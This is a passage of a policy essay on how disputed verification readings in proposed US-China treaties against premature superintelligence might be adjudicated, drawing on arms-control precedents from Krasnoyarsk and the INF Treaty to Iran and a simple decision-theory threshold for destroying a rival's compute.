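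The two plans differ more over what happens next. Under MACD, a state that acts could lose its own compute, so it has a strong reason to be sure of its evidence. Article XII forbids the target to retaliate against a measured action that meets the treaty's conditions, so that states can stop a superintelligence project without starting a war. If the target complied, the accuser would risk less by acting on a doubtful reading. But the target might not comply. If China blamed the reading on a faulty cable, it would say that the evidence had never been credible, so the strike fell outside Article XII and China was free to respond.

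### A council of two

A later version of the agreement gives the two powers much more control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) replaces the agency with a coalition led by the United States and China. At first, these two are the only members of its Executive Council, though others may join later. Scher and colleagues argue that decision-making should reflect who matters most in AI, and that a small council can respond faster than a large one.

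This council can act only by consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of the coalition's technical staff. Both members must also consent to challenge inspections. If Washington asked to inspect a suspicious site in China, Beijing could refuse by voting no, and Washington could do the same for a site in Nevada. The procedure works well against third countries, which have no vote, but much less well when the two leading powers accuse each other.

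For those disputes, the agreement relies on the United States and China to judge for themselves. Each runs an independent verification effort, and the technical staff must pass everything they receive to both governments, unfiltered. Both would then have the same official file, plus whatever their own spies had found. This arrangement is close to Plan A, but with a shared technical office.

With the 15-member council in one MIRI text, someone can always reach a decision, but the United States and China would have to accept being outvoted on a matter they may consider vital to their survival. With the two-member council in the other, neither country can be outvoted, so neither can be found guilty without its consent.

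Another proposal would avoid the problem by giving an international organisation, rather than either rival, control of most of the world's frontier compute. The organisation would at first make decisions the way the European Coal and Steel Community did, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours in the 1950s pooled two industries essential to war. Because it would run the machines itself, it would have less need to infer from samples what they were doing. But the governments would have to agree on who controlled the organisation, and the coal and steel states, unlike these rivals, were allies or becoming allies when they pooled their industries.

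### Six possible judges

The proposals include six kinds of adjudicator or substitute for one. An adjudicator has to be acceptable to both governments, see the evidence, decide fast enough for the ruling to matter, and have a way to proceed when opinion is evenly split. Nobody has tried any of these arrangements on a disputed AI verification reading, so the entries below are judgements based on how each would work.

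| Adjudicator | Acceptable to both? | Speed | Access to secrets | If opinion is split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state alone | Yes | Hours | Its own intelligence and whatever the devices release | Each acts on its own view |
| Two-party commission | Probably | Days, if both sides want an answer | Good, if each side trusts the other's experts with its secrets | Deadlock |
| Neutral third party | Only if they can agree on one | Days, if appointed in advance | As much as the accused will show | The third party decides |
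| Multilateral agency | Doubtful, since either could lose a vote | A week or more | Potentially broad, but more people could leak | A vote; a tied motion fails |
| Automatic trigger | Doubtful, since it could fire at an innocent state | Immediate | Needs only the audit result | No tie is possible |
| Open public scrutiny | Doubtful for research, very unlikely for customers' data | Hours to days | None beyond what is published | No verdict |

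The United States and China would most readily accept two arrangements, but neither can settle a disagreement between the two countries. If each state judges the reading for itself, they may reach different verdicts. A commission with equal numbers from each side, like those that served American and Soviet nuclear treaties, may deadlock. To break a tie, at least one of the powers has to accept in advance that it might lose.

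Using a neutral third party would require the least of the rivals, since they would give up control of one decision at a time instead of submitting to a standing organisation. But it is hard to say who would be neutral. The countries that host the data centres know the sites best, but they also gain money and influence from hosting them. Beijing would not be satisfied with an American ally, and Washington might not be satisfied with a country that depended on Chinese trade.

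It may be easier to agree on a neutral machine, such as the third party's computers in MIRI's sealed audit room. If the American and Chinese computers gave different results, the third party's could indicate which were at fault, provided neither government had tampered with them. But this would only settle what the correct calculation was, and wouldn't explain why a record had failed.

The council's timetable in the MIRI treaty is fast for diplomacy but may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. China's explanation and the wait for an inspection could take six days before anyone had entered the building or voted on a finding. Davidson estimates that an intelligence explosion in 2033 would take two weeks, which would leave eight days. On his estimate for 2040, the explosion would be over before China had to acknowledge the complaint.

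The comparison is somewhat unfair, because MIRI wrote its timetable for a world that had stopped large training runs and restricted research, where a cheater would have more work left to do. Even so, Scher and colleagues concede that a state with plenty of chips might break out quickly and leave others little time to stop it. The suspected machines would probably have to be off while any slow adjudicator deliberated.

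An automatic trigger would avoid the delay. None of these proposals recommends one, but a kill switch would make it possible, because a program could withhold the chips' codes as soon as the day's audit failures reached an agreed number. At the failure rate assumed earlier, a compliant data centre would average 10 failures a day, and a trigger set at 18 would go off by chance about five times a year. Setting it at 26 would reduce that to about once in 150 years. But a cheat whose violations raised the average to 18 would then set it off on only about 4% of days, so the cheating would continue for about three weeks on average before the trigger went off.

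Counting failures over a week would work much better, but a week is half the time available in 2033. No trigger setting would help if one bad update spoiled thousands of records at once. People would want to investigate before anything irreversible happened, but an automatic trigger would give them no chance to.

**Access to secrets.** Whoever judges a dispute has to understand the evidence, which may be what the accused most wants to hide. Kokotajlo suggests a variant of the AI auditor that MIRI cites. Inspectors would bring the accuser's models into the data centre on a device, let them report only whether there was a violation, and then delete the models and destroy the device. The technology for this does not exist yet, and China would have to accept an American AI as the judge of its conduct.

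Plan A would instead end secrecy in AI research. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that this would make it far easier to work out what the rules should be and to enforce them. At present, outside evaluators such as METR, which tests advanced AI models, have to justify every piece of information before they release it. Kokotajlo agrees about the benefits but thinks full transparency is probably the part of Plan A least likely to happen.

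Publishing everything could also spread a dangerous discovery. In the discussion after *AI 2040* was announced, one commenter proposed keeping such research secret and permanently stationing Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another pointed out that if someone found a way to build superintelligence with very little compute, both governments would know about it and either could use it in secret. An international inspector or a rival's scientist who learns enough to judge whether a technique is dangerous may also learn how to use it.

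### Different judges for different questions

None of the six does well on every test, but they could be used for different questions. The devices and a third computer could be used to check whether a record is genuine and whether a calculation gives the declared result. Engineers from both countries could look for the faulty cable, with a neutral chair chosen before any dispute. A standing panel could interpret the rules in cases like the million mathematics problems. The two presidents would then have to decide only whether a new technique is too dangerous to allow, and they would probably insist on deciding that anyway.

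Such a division would make each ruling smaller, though the states would still have to accept unwelcome ones. China might let a neutral chair decide that a cable was not faulty, even if it would never let anyone decide that it had forfeited its data centres. But the smaller decision can lead to the larger one. If the chair rules out the cable and every other innocent explanation, the United States will have a much better case for destroying the data centres, and China will know this when it chooses the chair.

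### Where governments stand

No government has proposed an adjudicator for disputed readings, but Chinese leaders' statements suggest which kinds they would resist. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that at the 2026 World AI Forum, Xi called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, along with "a consensus-based global governance framework". A year earlier, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had said that China was ready to take part under the UN framework. If consensus means that every major power has to agree, Xi's framework would rule out an agency that could find against China by majority vote.

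China might find an independent judge unfamiliar as well as unwelcome. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, argues that regulators in China's political system don't really aspire to independence. The essay is about national regulators, and China could accept an international body of a kind it would not create at home. But American officials would have reason to ask whether a Chinese expert on a joint panel was free to disagree with Beijing.

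The United States has not committed to such a body either. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither power has the political will for their agreement and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in 2023 that he favoured the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such an agency could do anything from publishing reports to ruling on violations. It would conflict with Xi's call for consensus only if it had to make a finding against a country whose consent it needed.

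## How have disputed readings been settled in arms control?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Guterres suggested as a model, has ruled on disputed evidence for more than thirty years. Before that, American and Soviet diplomats argued about such evidence in two-party commissions. None of the six cases below ended with both sides accepting a judge's ruling on the main charge.

| Case | Reading | Who judged it | Time taken | What the accused did | Outcome |
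|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vela flash, 1979 | A double flash of light, seen by one satellite | A White House panel | Months for the panel; still open | No state admitted a test | No official accusation |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, Soviet Union | Satellite photographs | A two-party commission, which deadlocked | Six years | Denied the charge and bargained | Confession and dismantling |
| North Korea's plutonium | Laboratory samples that contradicted a declaration | The IAEA | Two years | Refused access | A deal that postponed the question |
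| Iraq's weapons, 2002-03 | Intelligence reports and gaps in records | Inspectors, until the United States and its allies acted | Under four months | Admitted inspectors and denied the charge | Invasion; no weapons stockpiles found |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Two kinds of flight test | A two-party commission, then the United States alone | Six years | Denied the charge and displayed the missile | End of the treaty |
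| Iran's undeclared uranium | Particles at undeclared sites | The IAEA's board | About six years | Denied the charge and limited cooperation | Strikes; the evidence is still in dispute |

Inspectors clear up many discrepancies, especially when the accused government wants them resolved. Few outsiders hear about these cases, since disputes tend to become famous when they go badly. After South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, the IAEA's figures for the country's enriched uranium did not add up at first. South African officials gave the agency access to their old production records, and it closed the matter by 1993.

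### Two-party commissions

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences. A large early-warning radar deep inside a country could help guide such a defence, so the treaty allowed new ones only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In July 1983 American satellites spotted one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing inland.

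The ABM Treaty sent disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, where delegates from the two countries met in private. The commission had no neutral chair and no way to break a tie. The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, drawing on a secret government report, says the American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that a Siberian radar broke the treaty. Moscow claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Both sides agreed on where the radar was and disagreed only about its purpose.

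Soviet officials knew that the Americans were right. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's staff, wrote in an internal note that the antenna faced the wrong way and so contradicted the treaty. He added in the note, since published by George Washington University, that the Americans were disputing Moscow's explanations. Better evidence would not have broken this deadlock, because the Soviet Union, which judged the charge jointly with the United States, already accepted it in private and had good reason to deny it in the commission. The United States had also weakened the commission. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the Reagan administration played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, while press accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder.

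When a review of the ABM Treaty ended in Geneva in August 1988, the United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Soviet officials had been seeking something in return for removing it. One informally suggested that the two countries run the radar together to track objects in deep space, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the review. In an internal paper published by George Washington University, Soviet officials considered dismantling the radar if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years.

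Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze finally told the Soviet parliament in October 1989 that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The radar's location and direction had been clear since 1983, but Soviet policy had changed, and Moscow now wanted agreements that the radar was blocking. The delay did Washington little harm because such radars take years to build, as American officials noted in a statement archived by FAS (1988), and this one never went into service.

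The evidence against Russia's 9M729 missile was harder to interpret. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but it allowed tests over those distances from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to Dan Coats, the US intelligence chief, Russia first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one (The Diplomat, 2018). Either test could look lawful by itself. The violation became apparent only when American analysts concluded that both tests involved the same missile.

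The United States began raising the matter with Russia in May 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. It did not publicly name the missile until late 2017 and gave details of the tests only a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. For most of the dispute, outsiders could not judge the evidence. The treaty's two-party commission met in November 2016 for the first time in 13 years, according to *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif, 2016). Each side complained about the other, and they made no progress.

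Russia maintained that the missile could not fly further than 500 kilometres. An opinion piece in The Moscow Times (2018) responded, "OK, show that." In January 2019 Russian officers displayed the missile's container and launcher to journalists and foreign officials, and said that its range was 480 kilometres. They did not address the charge about the fixed launcher, and inspecting a missile's container does not show how far the missile has flown. American officials did not attend, and they could not demand an inspection because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

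Each commission let the accused state block a finding against it. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar was resolved because the Soviet Union came to want something that the United States was withholding. The dispute over the INF Treaty was not resolved, because by 2019 neither the United States nor Russia had much desire to save the treaty.

### The Vela flash

A nuclear explosion in the air produces a double flash. The fireball shines for about a thousandth of a second, the shock wave briefly hides it, and then it shines again for longer. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect this pattern, recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa. Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, all from nuclear explosions. The main suspects were Israel and South Africa, both of which had joined the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

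A White House panel of outside scientists, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not an explosion. Readings from the satellite's two light sensors had differed in a way that did not fit earlier tests, and sunlight reflecting off debris from a tiny meteoroid impact might explain the signal. Scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory disagreed, partly because underwater microphones had picked up sounds consistent with a test. President Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried one out. The US government has never officially resolved the question.

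The panel reported to the government that would have had to act on its finding. A finding against Israel would have complicated the peace Carter had just brokered between Israel and Egypt. The panel may still have been right, but this gave critics an obvious reason to doubt its independence. Under MACD, an accuser that stood to lose its own data centres might also hope for an innocent explanation.

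### North Korea's plutonium

Inspectors can estimate when someone separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Plutonium-241, an isotope in the plutonium, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the ratio between the two indicates how long ago the separation took place.

In May 1992 North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams in 1990. Inspectors wiped dust from the equipment at its Yongbyon site, and the samples indicated separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Much like a failed re-execution, this showed that the declaration was wrong but not how much plutonium was missing. The amount could have been a few grams or enough for a bomb or two.

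Inspecting two waste stores that North Korea had not declared might have settled the dispute. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both, supporting its case with American satellite photographs. North Korea replied that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on enemy intelligence. In March it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance in April and reported it to the UN Security Council, but inspectors still could not enter the buildings. A state with a hidden stockpile has reason to refuse inspection, because being found uncooperative is better for it than being caught with the stockpile.

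In 1994 North Korea spoiled the other main source of evidence, the fuel rods in its reactor. Inspectors could have worked out how long the rods had been there, but only if they knew each rod's position. Operators removed about 8,000 rods without keeping them in order. The United States sought sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war, and the Pentagon prepared a plan to bomb Yongbyon. On 16 June President Clinton and his advisers were discussing military reinforcements when former President Carter, who was visiting Pyongyang as a private citizen, phoned to say that North Korea would freeze its programme.

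The two governments then reached an agreement in October without resolving their dispute over what North Korea had done. North Korea shut down its reactor at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new power reactors. The disputed inspections could wait until the new reactors were well under construction. The agreement collapsed before then, so the IAEA never found out how much plutonium was missing, but the Yongbyon reactor stayed shut for eight years.

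### Iraq

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and sent inspectors back after a four-year absence. The United States said that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and had revived its nuclear programme. As evidence of the nuclear programme, it cited Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which American officials believed were for enriching uranium. The IAEA examined the tubes and concluded that Iraq probably wanted them for artillery rockets. It also found that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were forged.

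The inspectors settled one smaller dispute within weeks. Iraq was not allowed missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and its own test data showed that its Al Samoud 2 missile had exceeded that limit. A panel of outside experts confirmed the violation in February 2003. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and Iraq crushed about 70 of them with bulldozers while inspectors watched.

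This did not affect the larger dispute. On 7 March Blix told the Council that the remaining work would take "months", not weeks or years. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. Their own investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no revived nuclear programme.

Iraq was invaded after admitting inspectors, while North Korea got a deal after refusing to let them in. The outcomes also differed for other reasons, including North Korean artillery within range of Seoul. Even so, a government facing an accusation today could reasonably doubt that admitting inspectors would protect it.

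### The Iran deal's timetable

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a far more detailed procedure for disputes. Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and the other parties (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union) lifted sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and includes its full text.

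Under the Iran nuclear deal, if the IAEA asked to visit an undeclared site, it and Iran had 14 days to agree on how to resolve its concerns. If they failed, the deal's Joint Commission, in which Iran and the seven other parties each had a vote, had seven days to say what Iran should do. Iran then had three days to do it, so the longest delay was 24 days. The Wisconsin Project's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* points out that Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision without a Western vote, because five of the eight votes were enough.

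Complaints about other violations went through a longer process. The commission had 15 days to resolve a complaint, and foreign ministers could then take 15 more. A three-member advisory board could give a nonbinding opinion alongside the ministers' review or instead of it. Each side would appoint one member, and the third would be independent. The commission then had five days to consider the board's opinion. If the accuser was still dissatisfied, it could notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to vote. Without extensions, the process took 65 days.

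Under the Iran nuclear deal, the penalty was "snapback", the return of all the earlier UN sanctions. The sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's friends on the Council could not use their vetoes to protect it, as great powers usually can. No one had to establish that Iran had broken the deal. The accuser decided that for itself, and the timetable determined how long it had to wait.

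Like MACD, snapback was likely to destroy the agreement it enforced, because Iran had said it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. Governments mostly bypassed the procedure. The United States left the deal in 2018, and about a year later Iran began to reduce its own compliance. Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, filed a complaint in January 2020. A chart by Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, shows that the parties extended the first 15-day stage after nine days and then, on 4 February, extended it indefinitely.

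### The June 2025 finding and the strikes

A separate dispute concerned Iran's duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors had found particles of man-made uranium at sites where Iran had declared nothing, and from 2019 they pressed Iran for an explanation. The agency eventually concluded that three sites had been part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

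On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over the undeclared material and activities, in the resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or kept hidden, so it could not verify that none had gone into weapons. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. It supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States and postponed its formal report to the Security Council.

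Nineteen countries voted for the resolution, three voted against and 11 abstained, Murphy (2025) reported in *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*. Russia and China voted against it. Iran called the decision political and announced a new enrichment site, according to Iran International, a news channel based in London. On the same day, Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the campaign, which lasted 12 days.

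The board had not authorised or recommended force, and Israel must have begun preparing such a large operation long before the vote. The finding therefore probably did not cause the attack, though it gave the attackers an official statement that Iran was in breach. An adjudicator of AI readings would often have to issue similar findings, for example that China had not explained a failed audit and that nobody could rule out a secret training run. A government that already wants to strike can treat even an accurate finding as proof of much more than it establishes.

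### The quarrel over snapback

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later the Security Council rejected a Russian and Chinese request for a delay by nine votes to four, with two abstentions (FDD, *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort to Extend Iran Sanctions 'Snapback' Deadline*, 2025). UN staff hold that the sanctions returned on 27 September.

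Iran, Russia and China hold that the UN sanctions on Iran never returned. Their joint *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025) says that the E3's attempt to restore the sanctions was flawed and that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule. According to *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026), the three governments argue that the E3 did not negotiate in good faith, since Iran had signed a new agreement with the IAEA on 9 September, and that the E3 skipped most of the dispute procedure. They also argue that the E3 could not enforce the deal because they had broken it themselves by failing to deliver its economic benefits.

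The second argument is stronger than the third, which international judges have generally not accepted. The deal asks an accuser to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure, and the 2020 complaint never reached its later stages. Sedehi notes that the E3 had once criticised Iran for skipping the same steps. But the resolution's operative paragraph requires only that a party notify the Council.

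Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute over UN sanctions on Iran for both sides. "We'll be living in two parallel realities," Russia's ambassador told reporters (The National, 2025). Russia and China can back up their position because the committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus, so either can block it. In June 2026 the Security Council had to vote before it could hold a meeting on the subject (United Nations, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*). Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and two abstained.

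The negotiators had made the penalty impossible to veto, but Russia and China could still deny that it had taken effect. A kill switch would avoid that problem, because the chips would stop working whether or not Beijing recognised the decision. Beijing and Washington would then argue about whether Washington had been entitled to use the switch.

### Iran since the strikes

After Israel and the United States bombed the sites where inspectors would have looked for answers, Iran kept the inspectors out. It agreed with the IAEA on a process for resuming inspections, but cancelled the agreement after the agency's board passed another resolution that November, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

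On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, relying on their own judgement, as the attackers had in Iraq. Two days earlier, Omani mediators had seen substantial progress in a round of talks. *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that President Trump offered no evidence that Iran was developing a weapon. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said on 2 March that the agency saw no "structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons".

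A June memorandum between the United States and Iran was supposed to end their war and lead to a nuclear agreement within 60 days. *The Peace That Was Not One*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, questions whether such distrustful governments could build trust that quickly. Negotiators set up working groups on monitoring and dispute resolution, but the ceasefire broke down two weeks after the announcement. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated, according to Davenport (2026) in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. The two countries have since traded strikes over alleged violations, according to CFR's *Conflict With Iran*. Access for inspectors was also disputed. Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said inspections would take place, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there was no plan to admit anyone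 to the bombed sites.

Before the first strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% that weapons designers prefer. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify what became of it. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Western governments told the IAEA's board in November that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" for a year and a half. That means an unbroken record of where material is, and once it breaks, inspectors have to find and measure everything again. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that the IAEA doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is and has seen regular vehicle traffic around tunnels where Iran is believed to store enriched uranium.

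Trump said in November he did not need a deal. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister said talks were still possible if Washington was serious, Xinhua reported in *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

A strike on an AI data centre could create the same problem. It would destroy the network taps and stored records as well as chips, and any chips that survived or that the owner had moved beforehand would be outside the monitoring system. The accuser might know less about its rival's remaining compute than before it attacked.

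### Voting on inspections

Two other treaties differ on whether an inspection goes ahead when the council is divided. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection needs the approval of at least 30 of the council's 51 members, who have 96 hours to decide.

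If 25 members of the test-ban council favoured an inspection and 26 opposed it, the inspection would not take place. In the chemical weapons council, an inspection could go ahead even if a larger majority opposed it. If the United States and China could not agree on a judge, they might still agree that an inspection would go ahead unless nearly everyone objected.

Neither rule has been tested in practice. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, and no state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. The lack of requests suggests that governments hesitate to use even a procedure that strongly favours the accuser, perhaps because an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass them and invite demands in return.

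### Where the comparison with AI fails

Arms control disputes could go on for a long time because the forbidden activities were slow. The United States could argue about the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years because it could watch it being built. An intelligence explosion as fast as Davidson's two-week estimate for 2033 would be over before the Iran deal's 24-day access procedure ended, let alone the 65 days to snapback. A test-ban inspection team would have to arrive within six days of a request, but would then still have to look for evidence.

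A forbidden use of AI is also harder to define than a forbidden weapon. Negotiators could define a banned missile by its range and a banned radar by its location and direction. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that no such measurement exists for harmful AI. A limit on chips or electricity could still work much like the limit on Iraq's missiles. But governments disputed the purpose of the radar at Krasnoyarsk even though its position was obvious, and a computation's purpose is much harder to see than a radar's.

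The balance of power also matters. In the three cases where governments used or planned force, the accused was far weaker than its accuser. The United States argued for years with the Soviet Union over a radar and later with Russia over a missile, but neither dispute came close to causing an attack. The balance between the United States and China is more like the one in those two disputes, which is mildly reassuring. But in those disputes, neither side had agreed to put the disputed equipment where the other could easily destroy it, and neither had to decide within two weeks.

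AI monitoring could have an advantage over all six cases because its evidence can last. North Korea's operators could permanently ruin the record in their fuel rods by removing the rods in the wrong order. If China kept the data behind the failed record in Canada, auditors could repeat the test the next day on different machines, with different experts watching.

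## How strong must the evidence be before anything is destroyed?

Suppose auditors repeat the test on the record from Canada, the record fails again, and engineers find nothing wrong with the cable. American officials can be fairly confident that China's declaration was false. They still don't know whether China was secretly training a model or had logged a legitimate job wrongly. If it was training a model, they don't know whether that model could start an intelligence explosion. Only a danger of that size would justify destroying China's data centres and losing America's own in return.

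### No line as clear as a missile launch

Critics of MAIM, the theory that states will sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance, argue that nobody could say when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can let its rivals own missiles because a launch is unmistakable and warning systems can detect it in time for a response. AI progress, however, comes in small steps. If the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence, no single step differs enough from the one before to justify an attack, which Wildeford and Delaney call a "salami slicing problem". Even a rival that watched the whole project might misjudge how dangerous the AI had become.

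The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes a related objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data, which are harder to see from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Conversely, if China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, Washington might wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence and sabotage the data centres.

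Under Plan A, the two governments would declare their chips and publish their research, making another surprise like DeepSeek less likely. But they would still have to decide which small step went too far.

Dan Hendrycks, one of MAIM's originators, and Khoja (2025) answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They propose drawing the line at AI research and development that runs without people. If a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI on their own, they argue, sabotage would clearly be justified. They cite projections that this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals plenty of time to disrupt it, but Davidson's estimate for 2033 under Plan A, with its much larger stock of chips, was two weeks.

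Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. Law works similarly, since judges constantly apply words such as "reasonable" that nobody has defined precisely. Hendrycks and Khoja consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, particularly fragile.

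The proposed line is clear only at the extremes. A company could employ a few people to approve each experiment in seconds, then truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous. The comparison with law is also imperfect, because "reasonable" can constrain people when a judge eventually decides what it means in each case, and a dispute between Washington and Beijing has no judge. Vagueness may still deter a state that knows it is getting close to the line, but it doesn't protect a state that is nowhere near the line and has a faulty logbook. What happens to that state depends on how much proof its accuser demands.

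### A simple threshold

Elementary decision theory gives a starting point. Let *L* be what a government loses by destroying its rival's compute, which is mainly its own compute, destroyed in return. Let *D* be the harm it prevents if the violation is real, and let *p* be the probability that the violation is real. The government loses *L* whether or not the accusation was correct, but it prevents *D* only if the accusation was correct. On average, destruction therefore prevents harm worth *pD* at a cost of *L*. It is worth doing only when

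*pD* > *L*, which means *p* > *L*/*D*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that losing its new data centres would cost the United States $2 trillion, and that a secret Chinese intelligence explosion would do it $20 trillion of harm. *L*/*D* is then 10%, so the United States should act if it thinks the chance of a real violation is above 10%. If its economy comes to depend on AI and the loss grows to $10 trillion, the threshold rises to 50%. At $20 trillion or more, no amount of evidence would make destruction worthwhile.

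Kokotajlo expects the loss to grow in this way. Davidson thinks it would eventually extend far beyond the data centres. In his Forethought essay, he calls the cost "certain and enormous" because the chip factories and robots would have to be destroyed too, and with them, he thinks, the vast majority of the physical economy.

As the deal goes on, then, governments should want stronger evidence before they act, and they will have less time to collect it.

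The harm, *D*, might grow as well, since a faster intelligence explosion would leave less time to correct mistakes. If *D* grew as quickly as *L*, the threshold would not change. But *D* has little room to grow for a government that already regards a rival's superintelligence as the end of its independence, or of humanity.

People disagree about *D* more than about anything else in the formula. An official who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone might accept a threshold of 1% or lower. Another who expects it to give China a strong but bearable commercial advantage might never agree to destroy anything. The two could agree on the reading and on the probability that China had cheated, and still give the president opposite advice.

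*D* also includes a probability, because a real violation can turn out to be harmless. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo describes a case in which a new American president lets companies openly begin an intelligence explosion after some real progress in making AI safe. Nobody doubts what the companies are doing, so *p* is 100%. Other countries are uneasy, but they think things will probably be fine, so they decline to wreck the world economy to stop the companies. If there were a one in ten chance of $50 trillion in harm, *D* would be $5 trillion. A rival that stood to lose $10 trillion by acting would do nothing, even with perfect evidence.

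### What the formula leaves out

Destruction might fail. Davidson points out that a cheating state could secretly disable the kill switches in its chips, or keep copying its AI models to a safe place until the missiles arrived. If destruction had only a 50% chance of preventing the harm, the threshold would double. A government that needed to be 10% sure would need to be 20% sure, and one that needed to be more than 50% sure would have no reason to act.

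*L* may also differ between the two countries. In the comments on *AI 2040*, the critic of Plan A imagines that China's economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. China could then gain an advantage by deliberately setting off the mutual destruction, and a weak reading would give it an excuse. Even without that motive, the country with less to lose would have a lower threshold, so it might act when the other country, shown the same evidence, would not.

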